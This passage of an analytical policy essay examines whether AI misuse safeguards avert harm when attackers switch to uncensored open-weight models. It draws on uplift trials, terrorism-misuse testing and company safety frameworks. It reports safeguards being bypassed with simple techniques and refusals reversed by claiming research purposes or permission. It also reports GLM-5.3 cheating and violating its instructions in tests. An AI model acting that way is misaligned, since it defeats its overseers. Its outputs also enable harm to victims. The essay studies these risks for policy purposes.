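Two of the 14 models were uncensored open-weight models. They gave ready-to-use material, or better, in 22.5 percent of replies, compared with 5.6 percent across all the models. When the requests sounded innocent, the uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest predicted usability score, at 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. This Llama model is small enough to run on a gaming computer and is no more capable than Claude, but it scored higher because it complied with the requests.

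The data support a weaker claim than the one in AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, which concludes that safety training rather than capability determines the risk. Even if the two uncensored models had produced as much as a seventh of the replies, they would account for only a little over half of the ready-to-use material, so the rest came from models that nobody had uncensored. Mistral Medium, an ordinary model, also scored highest on providing information beyond a web search.

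We also can't estimate r from this study, because the researchers didn't test how much help Claude would have given without its safeguards. They compared strong models that had safeguards with weak models that didn't, which shows that a fraudster whom Claude refuses would gain by switching. The substitute isn't very impressive, though, since a score of 3 means a draft that still needs work. The researchers concluded that text models gave fairly little extra help with these crimes. They didn't test fake images or voices, which figure in much of the AI fraud that victims report.

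### Safeguards in the substitute itself

The developer of an open-weight model can reduce r for everyone else by making the model worse at attacks. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement it would have made without the removal.

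The model fails 19 percent of the test, twice the 9.5 percent it would have failed otherwise, which could matter in an attack that needs many steps in a row to succeed. If an attack had ten independent steps, each failing at those rates, the chance of completing it would fall from 37 percent to 12 percent. Real steps aren't independent and benchmark scores don't measure the success rate of each step, so the actual effect could be much smaller. Moonshot's approach has an advantage over refusals because knowledge a model never learned is probably harder to restore than a refusal is to remove.

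But weakening one open-weight model helps only as long as attackers have nothing better. If GLM-5.3 is as good at hacking as Kimi would have been without the weakening, an attacker can use GLM-5.3 instead and r doesn't change. Moonshot then has a less capable product, and the public gains little.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models they tried.

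### What the tests leave out

The best open-weight models need far more hardware than a home computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Willison notes. At one byte each, they would fill roughly a hundred high-end home graphics cards. CAISI ran even the GLM and DeepSeek models on rented data-center chips. An attacker can pay a hosting company to run the model, but the host can then see the requests and close the account, which removes much of what draws forum users to open-weight models. The lag is longer for an attacker who will only use a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one matched the frontier within a year.

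The testers were also experts, and AISI's simulated attack starts with the attacker already inside the network. The network contains a deliberately built attack route and has no defenders, so a model loses nothing by triggering an alarm. In a real company, one failure that triggers an alarm could end the attack, so a model that succeeds once in ten tries may be much less than a tenth as useful as one that always succeeds. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

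A model that can complete attacks can still be unreliable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed multi-stage attacks but also cheated and violated its instructions. An expert might notice a false claim of success, but the novices in the Cisco logs, who couldn't repair their own tools, probably wouldn't.

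Tests of single models can also understate the risk, because several models can serve together as complements.

Many attacks don't need anything close to the best model, as the British cybersecurity agency's account of recent attacks suggested. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic criminals have little use for newly discovered vulnerabilities, while years-old flaws are still very profitable. The months of lag matter most for attacks that no freely available model can yet carry out.

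## Comparisons of AI help with non-AI routes

Critics of misuse safeguards often object that whatever a model refuses to explain is on the internet anyway. If attackers could substitute a search engine, a manual, a forum or a knowledgeable friend and do just as well, refusals would prevent little harm, and relative harm (r) would be close to 1. The objection would hold even if every AI company adopted the same safeguards, because those other sources would remain available.

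But an attacker also has to find the right information, recognize that it is right, and use it. Researchers test how much AI helps with these steps by giving one group an AI model and another group only the internet. Dividing the internet group's success rate by the AI group's gives a rough value of r for someone who turns to the internet after an AI model refuses to help.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

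*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help with practical laboratory work, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

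Four members of the AI group (5.2 percent) and five members of the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6. That puts r at about 0.7, but it could be as low as 0.4 or well above 1. A value above 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

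The trial was too small to show that AI adds nothing beyond the internet, though people have cited its completion rates of 5.2 and 6.6 percent as evidence of this. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the work, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

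The result surprised people who had looked only at test scores, because OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Between the second week and the last, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

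Many commentators concluded that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice was also an obstacle. One task began with picking the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right pieces with a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 percent of those 29, rather than 21 percent of the 56.

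Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at that 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But it suggests that the trial no longer shows how much current AI helps beyond internet access. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with newer models.

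### Plans and problems on a computer

Trials done entirely on a computer don't test manual skill. In an early one, which the research organization RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with AI and some without, and the two groups' plans were about equally viable. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A much larger trial of a newer model gave a mixed result. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model on 527 people, most of whom had taken a course or two in the relevant science. Each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used a search engine, some used the model from the start, and some planned with a search engine and then revised their plan with the model.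 Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools had been used. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, beyond what chance would explain, in both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. The results for chemical plans are the best evidence for the internet objection. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 percent of cases, yet the plans made with its help were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. A model can therefore give excellent answers but little uplift if a search would have led to a similar plan. Because the standard was strict, uplift in the other three domains may have been moderate rather than zero. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had mattered and updated its filters. In a retest, any remaining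 advantage over a search engine was below the threshold.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on hard biology problems with definite answers. They recruited 57 novices, 10 of whom had no science background, and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and just over 17 percent with AI, or about three and a half times as high, which puts r at about 0.3. Novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted.

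AI made no difference on one of the eight sets of problems. For that set, the researchers had given every participant the published paper that explained the method, and the internet group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed most of AI's advantage because participants only had to interpret it, not find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is tentative. If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit to novices is help finding and recognizing the right source. The argument that the information is on the internet anyway would then be reasonable only for people who already know what to look for.

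In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with experienced people. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defense, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group's protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet, so RAND's finding of no difference does not hold for this model and task. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and having fewer fatal errors would help an attacker only if he knew enough to find and fix the rest.

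Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. This is a sensible way to track AI's progress, but it overstates what a refusal prevents in 2026, because someone Claude refuses can use other companies' current models. The better baseline for a safeguard is everything else the person could use now. Researchers call the risk a model adds beyond that baseline its marginal risk.

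### Hacking with and without AI

Non-AI methods should be strongest in hacking, where thousands of ready-made tools are available. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 penetration testers, people who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours, the same target network and the same attack computer running Kali, a version of Linux that includes standard hacking tools.

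Testers with AI scored 66 points on average for the weaknesses they found, compared with 27 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 testers got into the outer part of the network. The gap was wider in the internal network, which was harder to attack, where 13 of the 20 testers with AI found weaknesses, compared with 3 of the 20 without. If an attacker needed to get that far to do any harm, r would be about 0.23. With so few people, the data are consistent with values from roughly 0.1 to 0.7.

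The highest score, 158, came from a tester without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. An expert that skilled would lose little if a model refused to help. AI also made testers less careful. Those with AI made 505 attempts on systems they didn't have permission to test, compared with 8 by those without it. Criminals don't need permission, but indiscriminate probing could get them detected. The trial had no defenders to notice this, so it may overstate the advantage of AI against a well-guarded company.

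In several of these trials, AI alone did about as well as people using it, or better. The agent in the hacking trial scored 76 on its own, above the average for testers who used it, although it never got into the internal network. Models alone also did better than the novices who used them on most of Zhang and colleagues' problems. Trials of people using AI can therefore understate what an attacker would achieve by handing the task to AI.

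None of the trials covers help from other people. Hong and colleagues, for example, blocked email and messaging and let participants read forums but not post on them. Someone with a friend who works in a laboratory has a better non-AI route than the internet group had, although the friend may refuse or may report them to the police.

### Comparing answers with a web search

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, tested the objection more directly by comparing models' answers with search results. In a pilot published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 terrorist misuses of AI that the organization had listed. Testers wrote three versions of each request, one with a harmful purpose, one with a harmless purpose such as research, and one with no purpose given.

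The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. About a third of all responses gave real help with a weapon or an attack beyond what an ordinary search would provide. The models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Two models that third parties had stripped of safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

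Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user admitted to a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research. If every request that succeeded with the harmful purpose would also have succeeded with the research one, changing a single sentence would have reversed about three in ten refusals. Users who got help this way would have had no reason to turn to a library or a search engine.

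The testers set a baseline for weapons questions by having software run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond this baseline at least once, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

This is evidence against the strong form of the objection, that models never offer more than a search does. But "at least once" is an easy standard to meet. A model that gave 30 answers about such weapons, each with an independent 3 percent chance of beating the search, would have a 60 percent chance of meeting it. And an answer that beats a search doesn't necessarily make an attacker more successful, as Amazon's chemical results suggest. However, the baseline assumes a competent searcher, and a confused beginner might gain more from the same answer.

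Each test was one question with one answer. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds, since a real user would rephrase a refused request or ask follow-up questions. That is fair for compliance, but a longer conversation could also expose errors that make the advice useless. The organization also has a stake in the results, because poor ones support its campaigns for public safety tests designed by specialists like its own staff, and for developers to test, before releasing open-weight models, whether people can strip the safeguards.

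Its other reply to the internet objection is that a chatbot, unlike a web page, can correct a plotter's misunderstandings, settle his doubts and treat his plan as a serious project over a long exchange. If this is right, some people would drop an attack without a chatbot's encouragement, and the trials would not detect this effect because their participants were never considering an attack.

### What terrorists have used

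By July 2026, the same organization's tracker listed more than 30 real cases in which someone had used AI as a practical assistant in a plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

These numbers show that attackers use AI, but not that AI made them more dangerous. Many people now ask a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine, and plotters presumably do too. The tracker would include an attacker who asked a chatbot for directions, even if a map would have worked as well. To estimate uplift, researchers would have to compare these plots with similar ones that didn't involve AI. The tracker will also miss recent cases, because it depends partly on arrests and prosecutions, which can come months or years after the events.

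The terrorism researchers Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin are more skeptical, arguing that AI offers terrorists more efficiency rather than new abilities and that many predicted threats rest on worst-case reasoning. They say terrorists have usually preferred methods that are cheap, simple, and easy to get and adapt. If so, most would choose a knife, a vehicle or a familiar bomb whether or not a model helped them, and refusals would have little effect on how they attack.

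Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that an open-weight model without safeguards, running on a private computer, is itself cheap, simple and adaptable, and that no company can monitor it or shut it off. This argument is more convincing for models small enough to run at home than for the most capable ones, but small models are also less likely to help much more than a good search would.

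### How uplift changes the value of a refusal

Three of the trials give a rough value of r for someone who goes from AI to no AI.

| Trial | Measure of success | Without AI | With AI | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task | 1 (reference) | 1.4 times as likely | 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers to biology problems | About 5% | About 17% | 0.3 |
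| Yu and colleagues | Findings in the internal network | 15% | 65% | 0.2 |

These measures suggest that the internet was a much better substitute for AI in laboratory work in 2025 than it is in work done on a computer. None of them is a direct measure of harm, and the first is especially uncertain.

Suppose 100 people each plan an attack, and 5 of them would succeed using only the internet. If a model's help would raise that number to 7, refusing all 100 prevents 2 successful attacks. If it would raise the number to 50, refusing them prevents 45. The internet objection therefore holds in the first case, but only because the model adds little. It is inconsistent to argue both that a model gives attackers enormous uplift and that the internet makes refusing them pointless.

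The example assumes that everyone who is refused keeps going. The trials largely assume this too, because they paid participants and gave them hours or weeks to work, so they can estimate r but not the displaced share (d). If half of the 100 people give up rather than use manuals and forums, only 2.5 attacks succeed after the refusals. With the weaker model, refusing then prevents 4.5 attacks instead of 2. Refusing can be worthwhile even if the model's only advantage is convenience. When Britain's gas supply became safe, many people similarly did not turn to other methods of suicide.

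A small uplift can also matter if the harm is large enough. Two extra successes in a hundred would hardly change the total amount of petty fraud, but they would be a disaster if each one started an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift would double the total risk if people like the trial's novices accounted for about a quarter of the existing risk and AI didn't affect the rest.

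For many attackers, though, the best alternative to a closed model is now another AI model rather than the internet. Yu and colleagues chose their DeepSeek model partly because it rarely refused requests on safety grounds, and a hacker refused by a closed model could choose it for the same reason. That hacker would keep much of the advantage that the testers with AI had. The 15 percent success rate of the testers without AI applies only to hackers who can't get such a model or don't think to look for one.

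## How company policies and governments allow for switching

A company that refuses a dangerous request can't control whether another company's model will answer it. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all acknowledge this, and each allows the company to take other developers' models into account when it makes decisions about risk. The policies differ in what a company must do before it can do so.

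### Clauses on other developers' models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause on switching. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it would create a new kind of danger. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm," acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

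The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions are fairly demanding, but they apply only when OpenAI formally lowers its requirements. In every release decision about a High model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments," meaning rival models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but this review doesn't trigger the clause's conditions. Rivals' models could therefore affect a decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

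OpenAI was still using this version in September 2026, when it rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for that model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had already promised to revise the framework, mainly to cover safety during training.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit the company to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself. If Anthropic decides that AI risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison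 affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against people seeking help with known chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what its rivals do. If every competitor with a model capable of automating AI research can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic also promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its own models until it can. But the policy's list of dangerous capabilities leaves out hacking, the area with the clearest records of attackers switching models.

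Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the loosest clause. Before releasing a model capable enough to pose a serious misuse risk, the company considers several factors, including how well the model's safeguards work and what other public models can do. If similar models have few safeguards, the company reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." The clause doesn't require the company to announce that it relied on this argument or to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the other models. Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security against theft of its model weights if other developers protect similar models no better. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

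Meta has a Frontier AI Framework too, but outsiders can't easily tell how Meta applies it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against the framework, and that the framework doesn't commit Meta to publishing one. If rivals' models influenced the decision to release, nobody outside Meta could check the reasoning.

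The developers most likely to trigger these clauses may not have a frontier safety policy themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one by late 2025. The list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make the leading Chinese open-weight models.

### The marginal-risk argument

All these clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk. If everyone a closed model refuses switches to an open-weight model and does just as much harm, dr is 1 and the refusals prevent no harm. The company still pays for monitoring, and its filters sometimes block legitimate researchers.

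Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Google DeepMind warns that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

The argument is sound when dr is close to 1, but dr can be lower even when a comparable unguarded model is available. Some people may give up rather than switch, as with British gas and the PayPal customers, and removing the refusals would let them go ahead.

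It also matters whether the risk from a rival's model can be removed. A competitor can add filters to a poorly guarded chatbot or withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems," which describes open-weight models much better than a competitor's weakly guarded service. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses don't make this distinction, so either company could treat a competitor's temporary lapse as a reason to lower its own protection.

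All three companies also make money by releasing models, so they have an incentive to find the argument convincing.

### The shifting baseline

The main objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers accept any release that raises the total risk of AI-assisted attacks by no more than 10 percent. Ten releases in a row could each add 10 percent and pass that test, raising total risk to about 2.6 times its starting level without any single decision looking reckless.

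Two developers can also justify relaxing their safeguards by pointing to each other. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a rival limits this only slightly. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90 percent of attempts and the rival's stopped 20 percent, OpenAI could keep the promise by stopping 25 percent. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own judgment that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, which it would make after the rival's release had already raised that risk.

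A developer that expects others to cite or copy its release should count some of the resulting harm as a consequence of its own choice. Comparing the release only with today's models leaves out that harm. The comparison is still fair for a single decision, because the existing models will remain available either way. A company that kept strict safeguards only because it ignored those models might burden its users without protecting anyone.

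Another response is to measure danger from a fixed date. Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline, and OpenAI assesses how much a model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. A model therefore doesn't stop counting as dangerous just because rivals have caught up. However, the fixed date only determines when a model needs safeguards, and OpenAI can still let rivals' releases affect how strong those safeguards must be.

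Companies can also report absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's regular risk reports therefore let it signal concern about the industry as a whole. Such reports would help governments track the total risk, which is hard to see from a series of marginal comparisons, though they wouldn't reduce the risk by themselves.

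### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal-risk reasoning in 2025 when it decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI delayed the release that July for more safety tests. Because anyone would be able to retrain the model, OpenAI retrained it to carry out malicious tasks and tested how dangerous that version was. This is a much better test for an open-weight model than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not pose "substantially" greater danger than existing models, open or closed, and released it. Other people have since published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed.

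Özcan and colleagues call this standard "a moving target." They also object that OpenAI applied its own internal framework without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. There is no sign that either company needed gpt-oss to justify its release, and both might have released their models anyway. But these releases show that a careful comparison can quickly go out of date.

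Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 are now far more capable than the comparison models of mid-2025. This makes the decision on gpt-oss look safer in hindsight, since few attackers would now choose it over the newer models. It also makes the same test much easier to pass. A developer who applied it at the end of 2026 could use GLM-5.3 as the comparison and conclude that another model able to write working browser exploits adds little danger, even though a model with that ability would have stood out in 2025.

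OpenAI argues in a cybersecurity plan that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay in a few American labs for long. If so, a test based on existing models will keep getting easier to pass.

### Measures that reach beyond one model

Companies can make switching harder by telling one another about attackers. Details Anthropic published about one operation let OpenAI link it to another. If companies shared such details privately within hours, a banned user could lose access to several closed models at nearly the same time. This would resemble closing the forum where booter customers compared services. Sharing reports would not affect someone running an open-weight model on a private machine, however. It could also mean that a customer wrongly accused by one company is banned by the others too.

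Vetted access gives defenders capabilities that a company withholds from the public. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and OpenAI's framework includes trust in a model's users as one possible safeguard. Security researchers may switch to open-weight models if closed models keep refusing their requests, and vetted access reduces this unwanted switching. It also lets a company keep strict filters for everyone else, but the resale of vetted accounts weakens the arrangement.

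Rules for hosting services could restore some control over the best open-weight models, which most attackers can't run on their own hardware. A government could require hosts to verify their customers, watch for attacks and close accounts, much as closed-model companies do. It could also require websites that distribute weights to remove versions without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carries thousands of these versions. People who had already downloaded them would still have their copies and could post them elsewhere, and hosts in other countries could ignore the rules. But beginners would have more trouble finding a suitable model, and the booter and PayPal cases suggest that small obstacles can matter to casual users.

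The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, covers both open and closed models. It is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages them to add safeguards beforehand and explain the risks to anyone who builds on the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the French open-weight developer Mistral had reportedly committed to the code.

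Because of the code, OpenAI now also describes its risk decisions in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. Its rules for accepting risk make no allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further protection. The document also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework focuses on thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because of a rival, it would still have to satisfy these rules, although it largely decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

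Özcan and colleagues propose going further with a tiered system for open-weight releases. Developers would have to show that a model is safe enough to publish, with more evidence required for more capable models. For the most dangerous models, developers might give the weights only to verified users with approved purposes. The system would prevent a company from publishing a model that another company had judged too dangerous to release, which the researchers say can happen now. But a single leak would defeat the limits on who gets the weights, and license terms offer little protection after that. Meta's license prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

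A tiered system would also need broad international support. If only Europe adopted it, attackers could download models published in China or the United States, and the rules would burden European developers. Support looks limited because many governments want more open models. The US government regards them as strategically valuable. The declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which 64 parties signed, endorsed open-source AI for the public but didn't address the particular risks of the most advanced models.

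Governments can avoid some of these problems by protecting steps that every attacker has to take. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear facilities. Someone who needs DNA from a supplier faces the same check whether the plan came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, so switching models doesn't help. Bier recommends general barriers like this when there are many targets. However, DNA screening doesn't prevent other misuse, such as fraud, and attackers may look for suppliers who don't screen.

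### Withdrawing a model after release

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode and reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government could make Anthropic's models unavailable almost at once because everyone who used them depended on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

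No government has that power over published weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month, and an order to withdraw it could at most have stopped further downloads from official sites. People who already had the model could have kept running and sharing it. The same would be true of an American open-weight model, even though the US government has authority over its developer.

Withdrawing a closed model also helps most while attackers have no comparable model to switch to. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so if a government spends several months investigating a closed model, an open-weight one may have caught up by the time it finishes.

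For open-weight models, the government has to act before release. Lawfare reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days might be enough to discover that an open-weight model is dangerous, but the order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to take part.

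## What a safeguard on one model prevents: a worked estimate

Nobody has measured how many people switch to an alternative when an AI model refuses them, so any estimate of what a safeguard prevents must start from guesses. The following example uses illustrative numbers to help show which quantities matter most.

### One hundred would-be attackers

Suppose 100 people each want to use a closed model for an attack, and each would do 1 unit of harm if the model had no safeguard. The company adds a safeguard, and the 100 people respond as follows.

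| Response | People | Harm each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade the safeguard | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Switch to an open-weight model | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Use a route without AI | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Quit | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining harm is 46 units, so the safeguard averts 54 percent of the harm. A company that looked only at its own model would report blocking 90 percent of attackers. In the formula, d is 70 replacement attacks divided by 90 prevented ones, or about 0.78, and r is about half because the average replacement does about half the harm of an original attack. So dr is 0.4, and the safeguard keeps 60 percent of its gross gain of 90 units.

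The result depends heavily on the quality of the open-weight model. If the harm from each switcher rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the remaining harm is 63.5 units and the share averted falls to 36.5 percent, even though the company still blocks 90 people. A value of 0.95 is plausible for some attacks, since GLM-5.3 built almost as many browser exploits as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Change to the example | Share of harm averted |
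|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| The 20 who quit switch to the open-weight model instead | 42% |
| Open-weight model does 0.95 | 36.5% |
| 70 people evade, and the other 30 divide as before | 18% |
| Open-weight model does 0.95, and all 90 blocked people use it | 4.5% |

The last row matters because d and r can rise together as open-weight models get better and easier to use. Some people who would have quit or opened a textbook will probably use one of those models instead.

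The number who evade may also be much higher than 10. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, according to OALABS Research, which obtained his files. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. The models flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got all ten through by rewording them. Someone like him doesn't need an open-weight model, so it makes no difference to him how good those models are.

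If a company improves its filters, blocking each additional person averts only 0.6 units in the original example, and about 0.4 when the open-weight model does 0.95. Better filters therefore avert less as the alternatives improve.

The example also treats all attackers as equally dangerous. Suppose 90 novices would do 1 unit of harm each and 10 professionals would do 20 units each. If a safeguard averts 60 percent of the novices' harm and 10 percent of the professionals', it averts 74 of 290 units, or about 26 percent. Weighting all attackers equally would give 55 percent.

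### What a few months are worth

Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a safeguard on a leading model works in large part by delaying misuse. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, and its value depends on how they use it.

Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software. Attackers with the model would do 10 units of harm a month if none of the flaws were repaired. Defenders with the model repair the flaws at a steady pace and finish in a year. If both sides get the model on the same day, monthly harm falls steadily from 10 units to zero, for a total of 60. If defenders get it five months earlier, they have repaired five twelfths of the flaws before the attacks start, and the total is about 20. The five-month lead averts two thirds of the harm. If the defenders do nothing until the attacks start, the total is still 60 units,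 but the harm starts five months later. If the repairs take three years instead of one, the same lead averts only about a quarter of the harm.

During their lead of about four months, the defenders with access to Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. daily.dev's *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's progress report, says Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. The volunteers and small teams who maintain such projects were already overwhelmed, and checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. The number of repairs that reached users would therefore be a better measure of what the four months achieved than the number of flaws found.

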